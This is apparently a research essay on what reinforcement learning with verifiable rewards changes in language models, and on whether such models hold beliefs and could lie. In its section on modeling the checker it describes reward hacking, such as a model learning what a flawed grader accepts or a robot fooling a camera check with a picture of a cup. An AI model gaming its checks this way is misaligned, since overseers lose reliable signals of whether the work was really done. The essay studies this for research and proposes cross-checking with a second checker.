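Much of the research on what RLVR changes uses mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the first model scores about 2 percent and the second scores 80. With 128 attempts, the first scores about 92 percent and the second still scores 80.

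Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on problems in mathematics and programming and on problems that include images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In their own training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

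Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On a school mathematics benchmark, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also found the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

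In this comparison, distillation expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did not. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

The strongest reply is that the limit comes from rewarding only complete success, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In one test, they rewarded models for writing a particular line from a film. A model that initially wrote it 3.5 percent of the time reached 99.9 percent, one that started at 0.3 percent reached only 0.7 percent, and one that never wrote it never learned to.

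Clay and colleagues then trained a model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model gave the right answer, 117, in 3.9 percent of its attempts. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10.2 percent. When another language model also gave partial credit for reaching any of five steps in a solution the researchers had written, the figure rose to 92.2 percent. Some of the trained model's solutions combined steps differently from the written one.

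This shows that partial credit can get a model past a point where a 0-or-1 reward stalls. It is weaker evidence for a new ability, since the original model got five of 128 attempts right (3.9 percent) and would already have counted as able to solve the problem at pass@128. After Clay and colleagues trained the model to avoid the right answer until it never gave it, partial credit taught it many of the steps, but it still gave no correct answers. The partial credit also came from somebody who knew the solution, so it resembles a teacher's help more than feedback from a world that nobody has described.

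Another possible remedy is to control which problems the model sees. *DÉJÀQ* has a model rewrite its own training problems and keeps those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This value is highest for problems the model solves half the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

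The loss of range isn't universal, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a billion-parameter model through RLVR on school mathematics. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, a difference of only about three of the 128 problems tested.

### Rewards that carry no information

A model can improve even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. Clay and colleagues cite a finding by Shao and colleagues (2025) that random or incorrect rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models, but not those of other model families. Random rewards also changed how the Qwen models reasoned; for example, they used code more often.

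Clay and colleagues attribute this to what the model already tends to write. Likely answers come up more often, so they collect more of the random rewards, and training on a narrow set of problems makes them even more likely. If those answers are mostly right, accuracy rises. When they repeated the experiment with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, a Qwen model trained on 100 mathematics problems improved. When they trained it on 10,000 varied user prompts instead, it improved very little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

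Random rewards had the opposite effect on OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias toward correct mathematics. After training with them on 100 mathematics problems, OLMo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 percent on a test of school mathematics, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

Higher accuracy after RLVR is therefore poor evidence that the model learned from what the program checked. A fair test compares the model with a copy trained on the same prompts with random rewards. Only the difference in accuracy between the two can come from what the program checked.

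But selection can still affect whether a model's answers match the world. Suppose a network encodes both that birds are animals and that conspiracy theorists call them robots. It can start answering "animals" everywhere without any new information, by relying more on the first fact than on the second. In the terms of the persona selection model, this change would be the choice of a better-informed character. Karvonen's skill vector had a similar effect on the chess network.

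### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that some kinds of success require a model of the world. The paper considers an agent given goals with several steps, such as reaching one place, then another, then performing some action. It proves that if the agent does well enough at a wide enough range of these goals, anyone who can watch its choices can reconstruct how its environment works.

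Suppose a robot faces a stiff lock, and each turn of the key opens it with some probability P. The robot can choose to press a red button and then succeed if at most k of the next 100 turns open the lock, or press a blue button and then succeed if more than k do. A competent robot presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, then P must be about 0.7. We learned this from the robot's choices alone, so whatever produces those choices must contain information about P.

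For an agent that can handle goals of up to n steps, and whose chance of reaching each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the reconstructed probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. This bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

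They also tried the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstruction still had a low average error.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, can see which state it is in, and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and, if δ is below one half, to agents that choose at random. The extension matters for language models because they usually sample their output and never see the whole state of the world.

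Even so, the result is not very informative about the most common uses of RLVR. Clay and colleagues describe how RLVR treats the writing of an answer: the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the environment only adds that token to the text. Because nothing in this environment is uncertain, the formula guarantees an error of zero, but the "world" the model must understand is just the rule that each token it writes is added to the text. Checking a mathematical answer at the end doesn't change this.

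The theorem is more relevant to a model that operates a browser, runs experiments or controls a robot over many steps. But it applies to any competent agent, however the agent acquired its skill. If a base model with the right prompt could reach the same goals, it would have to contain the same information, and the reward would not explain why that information was there. The environment can also consist mostly of people. For an agent that negotiates by email, the next state is the other person's reply, so the required "world model" is largely a model of that person.

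Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The world model may also leave out rare events, since an agent can do well without knowing exactly how rare they are.

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how the two are related in practice in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained transformers to solve small and standard Rubik's Cubes. The networks received the scrambled cube's state only at the start and then had to produce moves. Some networks were also trained to predict the colors on the cube after each move. Probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from these networks, and editing their activations to represent a different state more often led to a move that suited that state.

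Gupta and colleagues then used a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. Among 41 versions of the network with different amounts of this extra training, those with more accurate probes gained more from the reward. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the standard one. Leaving out the networks with the least accurate probes raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. They justify the exclusion by saying that those networks behaved unusually. Some solved so few cubes that they earned almost no reward.

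This suggests that a good world model helps reward training, which is the reverse of reward training producing one. It fits the earlier arithmetic, since a network that can keep track of the cube will find a solution by chance more often, so it has more successes to learn from.

### Modeling the checker

A model in RLVR could also learn about the checker itself, because the reward depends on the facts only through the program that checks them. If the program has a flaw, the highest reward goes to a model that exploits it, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

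The film line is a harmless example. The program checked for the line anywhere in the output, so a model could have raised its chances by writing more, and Clay and colleagues had to subtract points for length. They also tried rewarding closeness to the line, measured by the number of letters that would have to change. A model that had been trained on the line beforehand then wrote the exact line less often than it did under the stricter reward, apparently because near misses scored almost as high.

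Checkers also reflect their writers' interpretations. In one problem from *DÉJÀQ*, a bank of fog crosses a city 72 miles wide. It starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes, and its speed "decreases uniformly" to half of that by the far side. The recorded answer, 384 minutes, is correct if the speed falls by the same amount every minute. If it falls by the same amount every mile, the answer is about 399. A model that reasons well but chooses the second reading gets no reward, so training rewards it for guessing what the problem's author meant, and in this case the author was another copy of the model.

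Röpke and colleagues expect malformed problems to disappear from their collection, because the model almost never matches the recorded answer and p(1 − p) is therefore low. This should work for random errors. But if the model tends to make the same mistake that produced the wrong recorded answer, it will match that answer fairly often, and the problem may stay in the collection.

A checker that makes mistakes creates the same problem as the vault example in the report on eliciting latent knowledge, where a reporter that imitates the human judges gets a perfect training score and an honest one loses points whenever the judges are wrong. Suppose a program grades answers to 1,000 questions, and on 20 of them it accepts a false answer and rejects the true one. A model that always answers truthfully scores 980, while one that has learned what the program accepts scores 1,000. Rewards from an environment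 have the same problem, because some instrument has to measure the result. If a program uses a camera image to check whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, a picture of a cup placed in front of the lens might be enough to earn the reward.

A model that exploits the checker may still have an accurate model of the world. The robot, for example, would have to know where the camera is to place the picture correctly. But the exploit shows that the checker's verdict determines the model's behavior. A second checker with different flaws would help distinguish true answers from exploits, since true answers should pass both checkers while answers fitted to the first checker's flaws should fail the second.

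### Looking inside before and after

These arguments leave open what RLVR changes inside a network, which Bangera and Gupta studied directly. They planted mistakes in a model's worked solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator, and trained probes to detect the mistakes from the model's activations. Over 13 checkpoints of RLVR, the model's first-attempt accuracy on problems rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, but the probes' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 (where 0.5 is chance), with no trend.

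The same method distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did barely better than chance during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its representation of mistakes.

The improvement being explained was small, however, and the earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RLVR. A probe trained on more examples at another layer scored 0.983 on average, which leaves almost no room for RLVR to raise the score. A mistake in a sum is also a fact about arithmetic, so the study doesn't show how RLVR affects a model's representation of anything outside the text.

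Robots come closer to that. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares probes on robot-control models before and after reinforcement learning. The probes predict whether an attempt will succeed, and their predictions for successful and failed attempts start to differ early on. But the probability of success depends on both the state of the world and the robot's own skill.

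A better experiment would use a small invented world with unreliable reporters. Researchers could hide a fire somewhere on a grid and train a network on reports from hikers, most of whom have compasses with the same ten-degree error. After this training, the network should place the fire roughly where the hikers would place it. Researchers would then continue training with four copies of the network:

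- one rewarded for sending a fire crew to the true location
- one rewarded for sending it where most hikers think the fire is
- one rewarded at random
- one trained on more reports, without any reward

The reward for the true location should also contain a known flaw, such as accepting one particular wrong square whenever the wind is from the north. That would show whether the network had learned where the fire is or what the checker accepts.

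*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes suitable measurements, which it applies to agents that have to keep track of a hidden machine. One is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a linear probe achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If m is 0.4, a probe that improves from 70 to 85 percent accuracy during training raises recovery from 0.5 to 0.75. Researchers should measure this on the same fixed set of reports before and after. Otherwise, a trained agent might seem to track the world better only because it has learned to stay in a few familiar situations.

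They should also change the encoded location and see whether the crew's destination changes too. If the reward only selects among abilities the network already has, probes for the true location and for the hikers' opinion should work as well as before, but the destination should depend more on the true location. If the reward teaches the network about the world, the probe for the true location should improve, and improve more in the copy rewarded for the truth than in the copy rewarded at random.

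## Does a language model have beliefs, and about what?

People can learn a fact from a language model without the model knowing it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a hiker who learns from tracks in the snow which animals passed in the night, though the snow doesn't believe anything about animals. The paper uses the comparison against an easy argument that language models have beliefs. On that argument, a model knows that Paris is the capital of France because it reliably gives that answer, and whoever knows something also believes it.

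Unlike snow, networks use some of the information they carry, as the experiments on board games showed. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to grant that a network's internal states represent the world, but they argue that this doesn't make those states beliefs.

### Truth as a standard

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective even if it is useful.
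2. Other representations have other standards. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you aren't, you have made no mistake.
3. What a machine learning model is supposed to do determines when its internal states are correct.
4. A base model is supposed to match the probabilities of the next token in its training data.
5. Its internal states are therefore correct if they help it predict text, whether or not they are true.
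6. So none of them is a belief. This holds even for an accurate internal model of the world, because its accuracy matters only as a means of predicting text.
7. Later training can reward truthful answers. Truth can then become the standard for some of the states, and those states can be beliefs.

Suppose a network predicts students' lab reports by representing steel balls as falling without air resistance. That representation is false, but it is simple, and the error barely affects the loss. According to step 5, nothing is wrong with it.

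Besides human feedback, Hofweber and colleagues suggest two other ways for truth to become the standard for a model's states. Developers could connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it on text selected for being true. Text that was true by accident wouldn't be enough. Oddly, this means two networks with identical parameters and training text could differ in whether they have beliefs, because only one developer selected the text for being true.

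### Three doubts about the argument

Step 3 assumes that the purpose of the whole system sets the standard for each part, but parts often have narrower jobs. A heart's job is to pump blood, although natural selection favored hearts only because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, part of a network might help predict football reports by keeping track of the score. If it represents a goal that nobody scored, it has failed at its own job, even if the reporter makes the same mistake and the prediction is correct.

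A defender of the argument could answer that the part's job is to track what the reporter believes about the score, rather than the score itself. Training can't distinguish between these two jobs if reporters are always right, but it favors tracking their beliefs if they are sometimes wrong. However, a network predicts some texts better by representing the fact as well as the belief. For example, if an author misremembers a date in a predictable way, a state that represents the correct date helps predict the one the author writes. That state helps because it is true, even though the author believes something else. So a base model could have a few states whose standard of correctness is truth, but probably many more whose standard is what informed people think.

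Evolution raises a further problem for step 3. An animal that took every rustle in the grass for a snake might have outlived one that judged each rustle accurately. If what a system was optimized for set the standard of correctness, false alarms that helped our ancestors survive would have been correct beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues can't accept this, because they hold that a false belief is defective whatever its benefits. They need to explain why prediction sets the standard for a network's states but reproduction doesn't set it for ours.

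They do point to a relevant difference. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while language models learn from text, which contains many. They also suggest that the function of perception is to show us what is there. But natural selection presumably gave perception that function because accurate perception usually helped. If selection can make truth the standard for part of an animal, it is hard to see why training can't do the same for part of a network. Mistakes still get corrected differently, though. Somebody who misjudges a stair falls, whereas training doesn't penalize a base model for being wrong about birds as long as the writers are wrong too.

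Step 7 depends on whether rewarding approved answers counts as rewarding true ones. Hofweber and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, since raters can only reward what they believe. Shanahan's account of human feedback in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) strengthens the doubt. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with either a compliment or an obscenity. If raters are told to prefer neutral answers, the trained model will write something like "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, we are then asking which likely words the raters would approve of, not what the model thinks of Frump.

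Training a network on approval doesn't rule out truth as the standard for what it represents, however. Children learn that whales aren't fish mostly because adults approve of that answer, and we don't conclude that they have beliefs only about adults. It seems to matter whether the adults are trying to reward true answers and would change their minds if they turned out to be wrong. Raters come close to this if they check answers and would withdraw their approval from false ones, but not if they prefer flattery even when they know better. Programs that check sums reward correct answers without relying on approval, but it is unclear why this should make truth the standard for what a network represents about birds.

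Even if step 7 works, two standards apply to the resulting model. When an assistant contradicts itself, it may have failed to be consistent, as a believer should be, or it may have succeeded in reproducing contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers can hardly tell these explanations apart in current models, and recommend training new models from scratch on text whose consistency is known.

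### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, a number from 0 to 1. Hofweber and colleagues propose to calculate it from the probabilities that a model gives to possible replies. For a claim p, they ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", to get as(p). The replies that disagree give ds(p). The credence is

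cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the replies that agree have a total probability of 0.27 and those that disagree have 0.03, the credence is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. Dividing by 0.30 removes the effect of jokes, refusals and other replies that don't answer the question. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p", so that they can compare a model's stated confidence with its credence. They think the probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone may be a good enough approximation in practice.

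A language model's probabilities are hard to interpret as degrees of belief because they are probabilities of strings. Suppose nine in ten writers on a forum say that birds are robots, and the rest say they aren't. If we read probabilities as credences, a base model that predicts the forum perfectly has a credence of 0.9 that birds are robots. But every writer may be completely certain, in which case the 0.9 measures how common the opinion is rather than how strongly anyone holds it. Post-training doesn't make the number easier to interpret, since rewards can raise the probability of an answer without any change in the evidence for it.

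A model's habits in answering questions can also distort this measure of credence. According to Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, apparently because it was strongly biased toward answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. The measure could assign a model with that bias a low credence in both a sum and its denial. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a model less rational and keep the measure. It seems at least as natural to say that the measure reflects the model's answering habit rather than its belief.

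One way to settle this is to test whether the number predicts anything else. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up when new evidence conflicts with it. If a model shown contrary evidence keeps claims with a credence of 0.9 more often than claims with a credence of 0.6, the formula is measuring something like belief. Otherwise, it may only be measuring how people answer questions.

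The formula also shows why the aim of truth would matter. Suppose that a model gives a credence of 0.6 to p and 0.6 to not-p. The Brier score measures the distance from the truth by adding up the squared errors, so lower is better. Whichever claim is true, the score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50, so they are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. If a model's goal is truth, this is a reason for its credences to add up to one. The reason doesn't apply if the goal is only to predict text, because the people who answer one question may not be the people who answer the other.

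### Who would the believer be?

Even if some state inside a chatbot qualifies as a belief, we still have to decide whose belief it is. The candidates include the network, an author it infers, the character it plays and the particular conversation, though there may be no believer at all.

Shanahan denies that the bare network believes anything. It may "know" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but he calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network may also "know" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", although those words state no fact. He accepts that a network can store knowledge as an encyclopedia does. He also accepts that a whole system built around a network could in principle have beliefs, if it could revise them in light of evidence from the world. He thought that the simple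 chatbots of the time did not have beliefs in this sense.

Shanahan also claims that a network's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. The experiments with truth probes make that hard to accept as it stands, since networks respond differently to true and false statements that nobody had written before. His requirement about evidence holds up better, and systems that search the web or run code to check their answers come closer to meeting it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) likewise accepts that enhancements to chatbots can make it legitimate to talk about their beliefs. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein dispute several skeptical arguments and defend the possibility that the network has beliefs, but they still call the evidence about its dispositions to act "not decisive".

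Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* would attribute the belief that rutabagas are sentient to the hypothetical author of the text. Since that author doesn't exist and so can't literally believe anything, the account is better understood as describing what a network represents than as identifying a believer.

Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator has no beliefs, "not even simulated versions", and that it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs either. On their view, a chatbot can't assert a falsehood in good faith or deceive anyone deliberately, and can only play a character who does these things.

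Marks and colleagues, who developed the persona selection model, consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant character, much as readers attribute beliefs to people in a novel. This works well for predicting what the Assistant will do, but less well for explaining some of its mistakes. For example, they suggest that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network itself doesn't know the number. Their account must therefore attribute something like knowledge to the network as well as beliefs to the character.

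In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes p if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes p. Chalmers deliberately leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. If one user has a model play Darwin while another asks it about modern physics, the two conversations could therefore contain different quasi-agents, and the one in the Darwin conversation could quasi-believe in the aether. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account describes the mechanics of a conversation but avoids the interesting part of the question by leaving out experience.

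In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) go further than Chalmers and argue that the characters plausibly have real beliefs. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who considers the lasting companion in a chat an illusion. Birch points out that ten replies in one conversation may come from ten copies of a model in ten data centers, connected only by the written record. Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges from the exchange between the user and the model and isn't inside any of the copies, so it can persist when the hardware changes.

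They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior efficiently, accurately and robustly. They argue that this view is plausible and would make the characters real, not that it is correct. They recognize that it excludes some characters. If Roberta and Callum play Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard, we could predict the game by attributing minds to the queen and the bard. But attributing minds only to the two players is simpler and more reliable, so on this view the queen has no beliefs of her own.

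This comparison lets us test their conclusion about chatbots. After persona fine-tuning, Llama spoke as Darwin and other historical figures but gave up most of their mistaken claims when challenged. Someone predicting its behavior from Darwin's beliefs would have expected it to defend the aether more firmly. The retreat is easier to predict if we describe Llama as a network that has modern knowledge and is playing a part, so Llama's Darwin resembles the queen. After Open Character Training, the model defended most of these claims, so attributing the beliefs to the character became more useful. By Dennett's standard, then, the best candidate for the believer may depend on how developers trained the model.

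### What the beliefs would be about

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) answers part of the objection that a network trained only on text can't have beliefs about birds because it has never encountered one. In the paper's example, ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student named Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

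Luke has never met Peano, and all he has read about him is one mistaken sentence. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because they rely on the history of the words and on experts who know the difference.

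A language model's training text has the same sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that describing the text as bare strings is a mistake, and that the model's words may refer to things in the world even if the model has no access to that history. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer, because it is unclear whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. Some people would also require a speaker to intend a word to refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke ends up talking about Peano even though he intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem, but they find a less demanding requirement about intentions more plausible.

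If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "birds" in a model's output can refer to birds even when everyone who wrote the training text was wrong about them. But this doesn't show that the model has beliefs about birds. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, and the photocopier believes nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the question of what a model's words refer to from whether the model itself refers to anything. We also can't learn from the history of the word "birds" whether an internal state represents that birds are robots or that some people think so, since the word refers to birds in both cases. To find out, we have to look at what the state responds to and how the network uses it.

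### Error and lying

The answer also affects what would count as a lie. Hofweber and colleagues define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, and they admit that their measure of credence can't detect lying because it relies on the model's own replies. A lie detector needs evidence of belief from another source, such as the network's activations. It also needs an assumption about who the believer is. If Llama openly plays Darwin and says that the aether exists, it is more like an actor than a liar, and Darwin himself would have been sincere. But a detector might still report a lie if Llama's activations mark the claim as false.

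The table gives the consequences for each thing that a model might be modeling:

| What the model models | What "the model believes p" would mean | What would count as error | What would count as lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Sentences that state p are likely; there is no belief in the ordinary sense | Probabilities that don't match the text | Nothing |
| The author of a text | The network represents the author as believing p | Misjudging the author; p itself may be false without any error by the network | Only the author can lie, and the network predicts the lie |
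| A character, such as the Assistant | The character's belief that p guides what the character says and does | The character is wrong about p, or the network portrays the character badly | The character asserts p while the network represents the character as believing the opposite |
| What raters or a checker will accept | The network represents p as an answer that will earn a reward | The answer earns no reward, even if it is true | Nothing, unless the network also has a belief about the facts and contradicts it |
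| The world | A state with truth as its standard represents p and guides the network's answers | p is false, even if every author and rater accepts it | The network sincerely presents p as true while that state represents p as false |
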